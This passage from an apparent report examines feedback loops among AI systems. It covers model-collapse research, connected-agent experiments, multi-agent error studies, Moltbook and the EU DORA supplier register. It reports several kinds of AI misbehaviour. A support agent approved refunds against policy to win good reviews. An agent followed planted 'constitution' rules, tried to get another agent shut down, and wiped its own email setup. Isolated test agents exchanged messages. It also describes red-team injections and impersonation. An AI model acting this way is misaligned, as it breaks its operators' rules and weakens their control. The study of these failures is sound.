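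The two systems may belong to rival companies. Sculley and colleagues imagined stock-prediction models at two investment companies, where an improvement or a bug in one changes how the other buys and bids. The 2010 flash crash had already shown how strongly trading programs can affect one another.

These loops are harder to notice when they act slowly. With a gain of 1.1 and one retraining every three months, a distortion takes almost two years to double. By then the owners will have changed many other things that could explain the distortion.

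### The holiday labels

A drinks maker apparently produced several hundred thousand cans too many because a machine-learning system didn't recognise the company's products in their new holiday labels. The system treated the labels as a sign of an error and kept triggering new production orders. This account is second-hand and doesn't name the company. Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news site, took it from a CNBC report of early 2026 whose source was John Bruggeman, chief information security officer of the technology company CBTS.

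Each order produced cans with the new labels, which the system failed to recognise, and this led to another order. If each unrecognised can prompted one replacement, the loop's gain was exactly 1, as with two mailboxes answering each other with automatic holiday replies, and production continued at a steady rate until someone stopped it.

Another possible reading is that the system counted the holiday cans as missing stock. A program that orders production to fill a shortage is normally a balancing loop, because new stock reduces the shortage. In this case the shortage would never have shrunk, so the program would have kept ordering. Bruggeman's account is too short to show which reading is right, but both lead to the same steady overproduction. A limit on total production would have contained it in either case. If the plan was for 100,000 cans and the program needed a person's approval to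 exceed 120,000, at most 20,000 cans would have been wasted.

The label was also an input to the system, although the label's designer probably thought of it as decoration. The system can therefore be seen as an undeclared consumer of the marketing department's work.

In Știrile ProTV's other example, IBM found a customer-service agent approving refunds outside company policy. Customers who got refunds left good reviews, and the agent began to favour decisions that earned good reviews over those that followed the policy. This is a direct feedback loop, since the agent's decisions produced the reviews that influenced it. It would level off only when the agent approved every request. Bruggeman advised having an off switch and someone who knows how to use it. The article adds that switching off an agent connected to financial systems and internal workflows may mean blocking several processes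 at once.

### Models that train on other models' output

Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and did not measure any of these loops. Researchers have since studied one loop through data in detail, in which developers of language models are undeclared consumers of one another's output. One company's model writes text that people put on the web, another company collects that text to train its own model, and the second model's output goes back to the web.

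Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested a simple version with a single line of models. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the original text and had it predict the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used that model to generate another dataset, and so on. They ran each experiment five times.

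The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A perplexity of 34 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The original model scored 115 before the extra training and 34 after training on the real text. Later generations, trained only on artificial text, did worse by "20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, the loss in performance was minor.

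Asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture but got the dates wrong. The fifth-generation model wrote instead about something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages.

Rare material disappears first because a sample can miss it entirely. If something occurs once in 500 examples, a sample of 1,000 contains none of it about 13.5 per cent of the time. A model that reproduces that sample perfectly will never produce the missing material, so later models trained on its output cannot learn it. Shumailov and colleagues called this loss of rare material early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

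Every artificial block in their design continued a piece of real text, which made the test milder. But they generated the text by beam search, which made it harsher, because beam search looks for highly probable continuations and so discards unusual wording faster than random sampling would.

### A normal distribution refitted to its own samples

A simple example of collapse uses only a normal distribution. We draw 100 samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable), draw 100 new samples from the fit, and repeat.

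Maximum likelihood measures the spread around the sample mean, which always lies a little closer to the samples than the true mean does. For *n* samples, the expected variance of the fit is (*n* − 1)/*n* times the variance of the distribution they came from. With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent a round, and after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original. Most runs end below this average because a few runs with large variances pull it up. In half of all runs, the variance is below about 13 per cent of the original by then.

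Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the formula's bias and keeps the expected variance at its original value, but the variance in a single run still shrinks towards zero. The median is about 36 per cent of the original value after 100 rounds and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Shumailov and colleagues proved their collapse theorem for this unbiased version. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) also proves that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 when each round has at least three samples.

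Meanwhile, the mean drifts. Each fit misses the previous fit's mean by a small random amount, and later fits don't correct the error because their data no longer includes samples from the true distribution. With maximum likelihood, the root-mean-square error of the mean reaches 0.8 of the original standard deviation after 100 rounds.

A little real data changes the outcome. The table compares four ways of choosing the data for each maximum-likelihood fit and gives the values that the fits approach after many rounds. The error is in units of the original standard deviation.

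| Data for each fit | Expected variance | Typical error in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples from the last fit | 0% | 1.00 |
| 99 from the last fit and 1 new real sample | 66% | 0.58 |
| 90 from the last fit and 10 new real samples | 95% | 0.22 |
| The first 100 real samples and every artificial sample since | 98% | 0.13 |

New real samples pull the fit back towards the truth. If ten of every hundred samples are new real ones, the next fit keeps only 90 per cent of an error in the mean, so the loop has a gain of 0.9 and old errors die out. In the last row, the fit keeps the whole error, but each round's new samples are a smaller share of the total, so they add less and less error.

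### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues studied the case in the last row in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), a reply to the earlier work on collapse. They argued that developers don't delete old web data each time they train a model, so they compared replacing the data in each round with accumulating it, which meant keeping the original data and adding every round's artificial data. They added no new real data after the start.

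Researchers trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, they generated a new set of stories as large as the original and trained a new model. When they replaced the earlier data with the new stories, the error on test stories rose for every model size and setting they tried, but it stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the earlier data.

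Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on, which might have explained the difference. But when the data was instead replaced with artificial sets that grew at the same rate, the models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the original data therefore mattered, as well as the quantity of data.

They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let *d* be the number of input variables, *T* the number of data points added per round and σ² the variance of the noise. With replacement, the expected test error after *n* rounds is

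σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*.

With accumulation, the factor *n* becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*². The data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total when they arrive, and they add 1/*i*² to the sum because the error is squared. After 100 rounds, the factor is 100 with replacement and about 1.63 with accumulation, where it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) supports the finding that keeping all the data avoids collapse.

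Their image experiments were less reassuring. With models that generate faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but details like glasses largely disappeared. The language results are also limited, because the "real" stories in TinyStories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experiment tested whether a model can preserve simple machine-written stories, and human writing has far more rare material that a model could lose.

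### What remains in dispute

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the artificial share shrinks towards zero, and that it can be worse in larger models. This appears to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two papers make different comparisons. *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on a mixture with training on an equal amount of purely real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit.

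The bell curve shows how both can be right. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the fit uses 10,000 samples and its typical error in the mean is 0.13. With 10,000 real samples, the error would be 0.01, about thirteen times smaller. With only the original 100 real samples, it would be 0.10, so the artificial data made the estimate slightly worse. Which comparison matters depends on whether more real data is available.

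Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, traced much of the disagreement to such differences. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without bound. For example, one chart shows an image model's error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. Its creators called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues called the same chart evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

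Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined an earlier version of Shumailov's language experiment. The error rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. They argued that this was not collapse by several of the eight definitions. They concluded that the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic assumptions, chiefly that developers discard all earlier data. Meta, for example, trained its successive Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and then 15 trillion tokens. Schaeffer was also a leading contributor to the accumulation paper, so this assessment is not independent, but the point about discarded data is sound.

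Later theoretical work has narrowed the claims on both sides. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that other models can still collapse severely. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that increasing the sample size fast enough can prevent collapse. In the bell curve example, samples of 100, 400, 900 and so on would keep the error in the mean bounded with no real data after the first round. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a preprint, calls collapse inevitable under pure replacement, but says that keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome.

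Papers do not yet fully agree about collapse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a recent review, still describes collapse as highly sensitive to even tiny shares of artificial data. The accumulation results make that hard to accept as a general rule. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a stable, structured dataset, though its model is much simpler than a language model.

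The gradual loss of rare material is a more credible danger than models becoming useless. Schaeffer and colleagues also took this loss seriously and noted that it could harm marginalised groups most. It is easy to miss because a model's average score barely changes when the model gets worse at something that makes up one example in 500.

Knowing how much machine-generated text remains in a training set after filtering, and how much older human text the developer kept, would be more useful than knowing how much of the web is machine-generated. Most machine-generated text has no identifying mark, so estimates of its share of the web depend on software that guesses from style. Developers also filter what they collect, so the share in a training set can differ greatly from the share on the web.

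### Links that an inventory would miss

A complete list of technical connections would show none of these loops. For the web page, it would connect the product system and the review system to the page but not to each other, because they affect each other through readers' behaviour. For the drinks maker, it would show the label-recognition system sending signals to production, but not the return path through the printed cans. The list might give a language model's data source as "public web", without showing that this includes the output of other models. The loop check described earlier would therefore miss all three loops. Even an inventory required by law, such as Europe's register of technology suppliers in finance, lists suppliers but not what their products learn from.

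An inventory could cover more of these links if it recorded what data each model learns from and where its output goes. Sculley and colleagues described a Google tool that did part of this. Engineers labelled data sources and the signals that models used, and automatic checks then traced the dependencies between systems. This works inside one company, where someone can require engineers to add the labels.

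People also link models by hand. *The Invisible Handshake* (2026), by Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University, describes users who paste one chatbot's answer into another for a second opinion. The second model tends to build on the answer instead of questioning it, so the user mistakes agreement for independent confirmation. Two advisers who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time are both wrong about 1 per cent of the time if they judge independently, but 10 per cent of the time if the second always accepts the first one's answer. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often this happens. Neither chatbot company's logs would show the link, because the pasted text looks like something the user typed.

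He proposes source tagging, a signal in each output that shows whether it draws on earlier AI-generated content. Like the email mark for automatic replies, the tag is lost when someone retypes or paraphrases the text. Developers who want human writing can instead select text by date, since text archived before chatbots became popular in late 2022 contains very little of their output.

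## Experiments with connected AI agents

Two chatbots stay connected only while a person pastes messages between them, but AI agents can stay connected on their own because they read messages, act on them and send new ones. Some researchers have given a few agents real accounts and observed them, which can show that a failure is possible. Others have run agents on hundreds of fixed tasks and counted the errors, which gives better evidence of how often failures happen. But almost all of these counts come from systems in which one team designed the agents to work together.

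### Six agents with their own accounts

The most comprehensive study of agents with real accounts is *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026). They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat channels, files, scheduled tasks and a command line. Each agent ran continuously on its own rented virtual machine, with an email account and access to the chat service Discord. It could run commands without restriction and edit any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. Four agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared one Discord server. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6, from the US company Anthropic, and shared a second server.

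For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them. Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings, but other people could message it. The agents mostly did what strangers asked if the request didn't look harmful.

People started most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw was supposed to prompt each agent every 30 minutes to check a to-do list, and the agents could also schedule tasks, but both mechanisms often failed during the study. Even after a software update, the agents rarely used either mechanism without detailed instructions. If a half-hourly check found nothing to do, the agent sent a fixed reply that the software discarded, so the reply could not trigger another message, much like an email bounce with an empty return address.

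### A false alarm and a nine-day exchange

The experiment on loops grew out of a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut down Flux. It later turned out that another person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

Shapira and colleagues then tried to produce a loop on purpose. Someone other than the owner gave the instructions each time:

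1. Ash had to watch its files until nothing changed. It found one recently changed file, checked at growing intervals for about three minutes and stopped.
2. Ash had to write the time of each check into the file it was watching, so that every check would cause a change. It started two background programs, one to write and one to watch, neither of which had an end, and reported that the job was done.
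3. Ash had to contact Flux and compare recent projects. Flux treated its own earlier messages in the channel as those of a second Flux, and began posting its source code for comparison. After about six minutes it resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.
4. Ash and Flux each had to answer whatever the other posted, adding a follow-up question. They exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

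The two background programs were infinite loops, but nothing grew from one repetition to the next. Flux's confusion was a feedback loop involving only one agent, because Flux's output went into the channel and came back as input. Its messages carried its user ID. Email responders rely on similar marks to avoid answering each other, but here the ID helped cause the mistake, because Flux took it as a sign that it had a twin. Ash wrote a correct diagnosis of the error but did not step in.

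The nine-day exchange had a gain of 1, like the holiday notices that Ana's and Ben's mailboxes sent each other. The instructions required one reply to every message, and the follow-up question meant there was always something to answer. The experiment is evidence that agents will keep up a loop they are told to start, but much weaker evidence that they would start one unasked.

Ash and Flux turned the conversation into a joint project of their own, designing a protocol for coordinating agents. Flux also scheduled a task to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. If Flux missed a message at first, it could still answer at the next check, so an agent can make a loop more durable while the loop is running.

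The cost was small. The exchange used 60,000 tokens, or about 45,000 English words, at an average of 280 tokens an hour. If the messages averaged 300 tokens, there were about 200 of them, a little over an hour apart. Two programs that replied within ten seconds would have sent the same number in about half an hour, so the slow pace limited the cost, as the once-a-day price checks did for the book sellers. However, the 60,000 figure may not include all the tokens processed. A language model has to process the earlier conversation again before each reply, and doing that in full for 200 replies would take about 6 million tokens. OpenClaw shortens long histories, so the real total would have been lower.

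Shapira and colleagues give two accounts of what happened to the exchange. In one, it was still going when they wrote, and in the other, the owner stepped in after more than a week. Neither agent stopped it. A limit of 20 messages would have ended it within about a day at the pace assumed above. Someone else started the exchange, but it used the owner's computing budget, so the owner had the stronger reason to set a limit.

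Letting the agent decide when to stop replying is a weaker safeguard. In another case, a researcher pressed Ash to leave the server, and Ash said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding. It still replied whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to mute the channel. Moore's seven-day limit on repeat replies works better because the surrounding program enforces it, whatever the next message contains.

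### Bad instructions and useful warnings

Agents also passed instructions to each other. One researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution", a set of rules for running the chat server, and to save a link to it in its memory. The link led to a web page that the researcher could still edit, and the researcher later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in unusual ways. On one of these, Ash emailed Flux to try to make it shut down. Ash also shared the link with Jarvis without being told to, which gave the researcher a way to influence a second agent. This was a one-step cascade. It would have become a reinforcing loop if Jarvis's behaviour had led Ash to spread the rules further.

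A researcher tried to start a wider cascade by asking an agent to publish a fake system notice. The notice contained hidden instructions for any agent that read it, such as emailing its identifiers to an outside address. The agent asked to publish it decoded the hidden text and refused.

Contact between agents sometimes reduced errors. A researcher without authority asked both Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When the two later posted summaries of their day in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira replied that it would stop complying.

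Their agreement was less useful on another occasion, when a researcher emailed both agents, posing as their owner, and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the email. But they checked by asking the Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the email were true, and then praised each other for catching the trick. As with the second chatbot that builds on the first one's answer, the second agent's agreement made the conclusion seem more certain but added no new information.

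### What the cases leave open

Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, and one example is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists. They did not try to estimate success rates, and their cases can't be used to do so because they did not record every failed attempt. In one case, several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them succeeded by opening a new private channel, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions.

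Even with complete records, four looping attempts would be too few to show how often such attempts produce a lasting exchange between agents. One of the four did. If they had been repeated trials of the same thing, which they were not, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent.

Larger samples can have a similar gap. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the ways communication between agents breaks down over several rounds. The categories can help someone recognise a failing conversation, but because the paper draws only on runs that ended in a wrong answer, it cannot show how often the same breakdowns occur in conversations that end well.

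### How many failures lie between agents

The most widely used classification is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and co-authors published in 2025. It covers 1,642 traces, or records of everything a group of agents did in one run, from seven frameworks (software kits for building such groups), according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). A language model labelled the traces with 14 kinds of failure in three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the finished work. For an earlier, smaller version, expert human annotators examined five frameworks on 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Better role definitions and coordination of the agents were not enough to fix the problems.

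*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports applying the classification to its own agents' runs. It attributes 32.3 per cent of failures to problems between agents and 23.5 per cent to poor checking, which leaves about 44 per cent for design faults.

The one-third figure for failures "between agents" overstates how much of the trouble requires two agents. The largest item in that third, at 13.2 per cent of all failures, is agents acting against their own stated reasoning. Another 7.4 per cent is agents wandering off their task. Either can happen to an agent working alone. The remaining items are restarting a conversation for no reason, failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which together make up 11.7 per cent, or about one failure in eight. The taxonomy is still a sensible guide to repairs.

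The MAST taxonomy also labels few failures as feedback loops. Its most common failure, at 15.7 per cent, is an agent repeating steps without making progress, which the taxonomy treats as a design fault. Shapira and colleagues note that the MAST study also found circular exchanges that used up tokens, so some of these loops involve several agents. The taxonomy's three categories don't distinguish a repeating conversation from a mistake that passes from one agent to the next.

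### Errors that later agents did not catch

When agents work in a pipeline, each passing its work to the next, researchers can trace a mistake from step to step. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) had a planner propose an answer, an executor work through the problem with that proposal in view, and a critic review the result. The test set had 673 multiple-choice questions, with 263 from standardised exams (AGIEval), 283 on formal logic (LogiQA) and 127 on programming (PythonIO). Barrak tested eight combinations of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which is listed as version 3.5 in one part of the paper and version 4 in another.

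According to Barrak's tables, in the pipelines with a structured handoff, where the software checked each agent's output and passed it on in a fixed format, the planner was wrong in 901 of 5,384 cases and the final answer was wrong in about 692. The later agents therefore reduced the number of errors by about 23 per cent, after allowing for the right answers they spoiled. Barrak also gives a "repair rate" for each model in each role, ranging from 1.27 to 10.01 per cent, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all answers or only of the wrong ones, so the error counts are the safer measure.

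The results varied with the reviewers. The table shows two pipelines that began with GPT-4o as planner, and the planner's error rate is combined across both.

| Test | Planner wrong | Final answer wrong, GPT-4o in every role | Final answer wrong, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 40.5% | 22.8% | 9.1% |
| LogiQA | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.4% |
| PythonIO | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% |

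On the logic and programming questions, two further passes by GPT-4o left its error rate unchanged, though it removed almost half of its own errors on the exam questions. A reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the planner has little chance of finding them, and the stronger reviewers removed far more errors. However, Gemini got 15.6 per cent of the logic questions wrong when working alone and 19.4 per cent when reviewing two earlier answers. The difference is 11 questions and may be chance, but it suggests that an early mistake can also mislead a capable reviewer.

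A later agent can also spoil correct answers from earlier ones. Gemini alone answered 99.2 per cent of the programming questions correctly. When two Gemini stages passed their answers to GPT-4o without the structured handoff, accuracy dropped to 71.7 per cent, close to the 69.3 per cent GPT-4o scored alone. With the structured handoff, it was 98.4 per cent. The format of a connection between agents can therefore matter as much as the choice of agents, though the structured handoff made little difference on the logic questions. Pipelines with a handoff cost about two to three times as much as a single model, and none beat Gemini alone by more than about one percentage point.

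Barrak could assign each error to a stage because multiple-choice questions have known right answers. People running live pipelines usually don't have the right answer, so a mistake passed from one stage to the next is harder to notice and trace. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a case, in which agents had to estimate a probability. The later stages did not check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the last one gave a confident answer anyway. In another case in the paper, agents criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared.

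### Error growth under five arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of connecting agents. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5. The six sets of tasks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, repairs to real software and command-line jobs. Most settings used 50 to 100 tasks, but the last two sets used only 20. Every arrangement had the same average budget of 4,800 tokens per trial, so a team could not score higher simply by using more tokens. One model was unavailable for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

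The study's best-known figures measure how far errors grow. The last column below is calculated from the average success rates.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Error growth | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | Nobody, and a final step joins the answers | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
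| Hybrid | A coordinator with each agent, and some agents with each other | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | A coordinator with each agent | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the 17.2 figure from the tokens in the agents' records, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that the agents gave seventeen times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the growth in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, and their average success rates give a range of 0.98 to 1.18. In their statistical analysis, the error-growth figure had no significant effect on success once other measures were included.

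The largest number cannot come from a feedback loop either, because the independent agents never exchanged messages and so no effect could return to its source. Their mistakes went straight into the combined answer because nobody compared their answers first. In the centralised arrangement, the coordinator checked the agents' answers, and Kim and colleagues credit this for the lower figure.

The kind of task mattered more than how the agents were arranged. On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. In financial analysis, where several agents could research separate questions at once, a coordinated team raised success from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before, independent agents lowered success from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent. To make one simple object, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished in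 three turns. A team split the same job among a recipe researcher, an inventory checker and a builder, though only the builder was necessary.

Conversation also grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns, *T*, to the number of agents, *n*, as

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

By this formula, six agents need about 69 turns and ten need about 157, compared with a measured 7.2 for a single agent. At 157 turns, a budget of 4,800 tokens leaves about 31 tokens per turn, or a sentence or two. The ten-agent figure is an extrapolation. The experiment used a fixed budget, and in a live system without one, the same growth in turns would raise the bill.

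### Telling a cascade from a loop

Barrak's pipeline is a cascade, because the critic's verdict never goes back to the planner. If it did, the three agents would form a loop, which could be balancing or reinforcing depending on whether each pass removed more errors than it added.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) provides a formula for the difference by treating an error as an infection. Let **s**(*t*) be a list of numbers showing how strongly each agent holds the error in round *t*. In each round, an agent passes the error along a connection at rate β and drops it at rate δ. The matrix *A* records who receives messages from whom, and the identity matrix *I* carries each agent's own state forward. While the error is still rare,

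**s**(*t* + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)*I* + β*A*) **s**(*t*).

The loop gain for the whole group is (1 − δ) + βρ(*A*). The error grows if this is above 1, that is, if βρ(*A*) > δ. The term ρ(*A*), the largest growth factor of the matrix *A*, measures how strongly the connections feed back on themselves. If messages flow only one way, no path returns to its start, so ρ(*A*) is zero.

Suppose there are six agents, β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3:

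| Connections | ρ(*A*) | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.70 |
| One-way ring | 1 | 0.80 |
| A hub that exchanges messages with five others | 2.24 | 0.92 |
| Everyone with everyone | 5 | 1.20 |

With identical agents, the error dies out in three of these groups and runs away in the fourth. If agents dropped errors at a rate (δ) of 0.2 instead of 0.3, the hub's gain would be 1.02, and its errors would run away too. The chain's gain stays below 1 for any δ above zero, but errors can still do damage there. If β were 0.5, the error would reach more agents for several rounds before fading, as in a cascade. If δ were zero, as it nearly was when GPT-4o reviewed its own logic answers, the error would never fade.

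*From Spark to Fire* fits a fuller version of this model to four arrangements of agents, and the curves follow the observed spread closely. Errors reached the whole group fastest when agents had many connections or shared a hub. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found the least error growth with a central coordinator, but the hubs in the two studies did different jobs. A coordinator that checks answers before combining them has a high δ at the point every message passes through. A hub that only relays messages can spread an error to the whole group in a round or two.

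The model is hard to apply to systems with several owners. Each owner could estimate how often their own agent drops an error, but calculating ρ(*A*) requires a map of all the connections, which nobody has.

### Moltbook and the people behind the posts

The largest collection of connected agents formed outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents register with an access key and need not be linked to a human operator. A copy of the site's homepage in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. These are the site's own counts, and they average about four comments and half a post per registered agent.

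The average of eight comments per post doesn't show how strongly the agents set each other off. If every post and comment prompted further comments at the same rate, the growth from 1.5 million posts to 13.5 million messages would imply a gain of 0.89, close to the value of 1 at which a loop runs away. But the totals would be the same if every post drew eight comments and no comment drew a reply, in which case there would be no loop. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leans towards the second case. It finds that the site is well connected overall, with short paths between agents, but raises the possibility that the activity only looks like social life and contains little sustained exchange.

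Researchers disagree about how much people steered the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part in the interaction. This is true in the narrow sense that people can only watch the site, but an agent's owner can tell it what to post. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces are not enough to distinguish human prompting from the agents' own activity, even for early sensations such as "Crustafarianism", a mock religion about memory and identity.

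OpenClaw agents can use Moltbook with or without a person's prompting. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) explains that the software's periodic checks let an agent visit the site without its user. In the *Agents of Chaos* laboratory, however, agents running the same software seldom acted without prompting, and people had to repair the scheduled checks. This makes it plausible that people heavily steered the agents on Moltbook in its first weeks, but it doesn't show what percentage of the activity they steered. The closest thing to a measurement would come from the owners' logs, which would record whether a person's message or a timer preceded each post, but the site's visitors and other owners can't see them.

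The false alarm with Ash and Flux shows why it matters whether a person or the agents keep a conversation going. A conversation that a person restarts every few messages ends when that person loses interest, but if the agents keep it going themselves, someone has to stop it.

### Agents with different owners

None of these experiments quite reproduces a supersystem. Ash and Flux ran the same model on the same software, apparently for the same owner. Barrak's pipelines combined models from three companies, but Barrak assigned the roles and wrote the handoffs. Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixed-model teams, some with models from more than one company. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams without one scored 2 points higher. These results bear on whether different models can cooperate when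 one designer wants them to, but they don't cover agents whose owners have separate purposes and have never coordinated with each other. Few organisations had deliberately connected their agents to one another's by mid-2026.

*Agents of Chaos* describes one small example of an unplanned link between agents. The agent Ash wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret and later described the episode on Moltbook. Another agent used that account as evidence to put Ash on a public "arrests" list for stealing credentials. The researchers learned of the listing the next day, and only because acquaintances outside the laboratory told them.

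Attempts to keep agents apart can also fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 test agents exchanged messages in July 2026 even though they should have had no contact with one another.

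## Europe's register of technology suppliers in finance

Nobody has mapped the connections between different owners' AI agents, but European law now requires something similar for the technology that financial firms buy. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since 17 January 2025, requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for information and communications technology. Supervisors collect and combine the registers every year. Few industries, if any, have a more complete inventory, so DORA is a good test of whether an inventory can reveal unplanned feedback loops.

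Banks and insurers run much of their business on other companies' systems. European supervisors linked almost one third of the financial sector's major technology incidents in 2025 to suppliers or other outside organisations, according to *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026), a notice from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV.

### What a firm has to record

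The Act (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website) covers every contract for technology services. Firms must separate the contracts that support "critical or important functions" from the rest. Roughly, a function is critical or important if its failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) provides the forms, which are 15 linked tables with instructions for each column. It lists 21 types of financial firm, including banks, insurers, trading venues and crowdfunding platforms.

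For every contract, the firm records the supplier, the type of service, the function it supports, the yearly cost, and the start and end dates. If the function is critical or important, the firm adds details such as notice periods, the country where the supplier provides the service, and how badly the function would suffer if the service stopped. The firm rates this last item on a four-level scale, where the top level, "full reliance", means a disruption would interrupt the function immediately, severely and for a long time. Other columns cover how quickly the firm aims to restore each function, how hard the supplier would be to replace, and whether the firm has a plan for leaving the supplier.

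A separate table describes the supply chain. A supplier under contract with the firm has rank 1, its subcontractors have rank 2, and so on. Each subcontractor's row also identifies the company that receives its service, so a supervisor can rebuild the chain. For most contracts, firms list only subcontractors that "effectively underpin" a service for a critical or important function, meaning those whose disruption would impair the service's security or continuity.

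### From the registers to 19 critical suppliers

Each firm reports to its national supervisor at least once a year, provides the full register on request, and gives timely notice of any planned contract that supports a critical function. The European Banking Authority (EBA) confirmed in a published answer to a firm's question that the yearly submission generally satisfies the reporting duty. National supervisors pass the registers to the EU's three financial authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. The deadline was 30 April in 2025 and is 31 March in later years, according to RegAlert's *ESAs Decision on reporting of information for CTPP designation (corrigendum consolidated)* (2025).

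The three authorities used the 2025 registers to decide which suppliers the whole sector depends on. As the securities authority explained in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they assessed the data together with national supervisors, then notified the suppliers they considered critical and gave them a chance to respond. The Act sets four criteria:

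- how much damage a large failure would do, given the number and size of the supplier's customers
- how important those customers are to the financial system
- how far firms' critical functions rely on the supplier, directly or through subcontractors
- how hard the supplier would be to replace

Combining the registers is most useful for finding indirect reliance. Suppose 40 banks buy software from 40 different companies, all of which rent servers from one cloud provider. Each bank can find that provider in its own register, but someone has to combine the registers to see that a single failure there could stop all 40.

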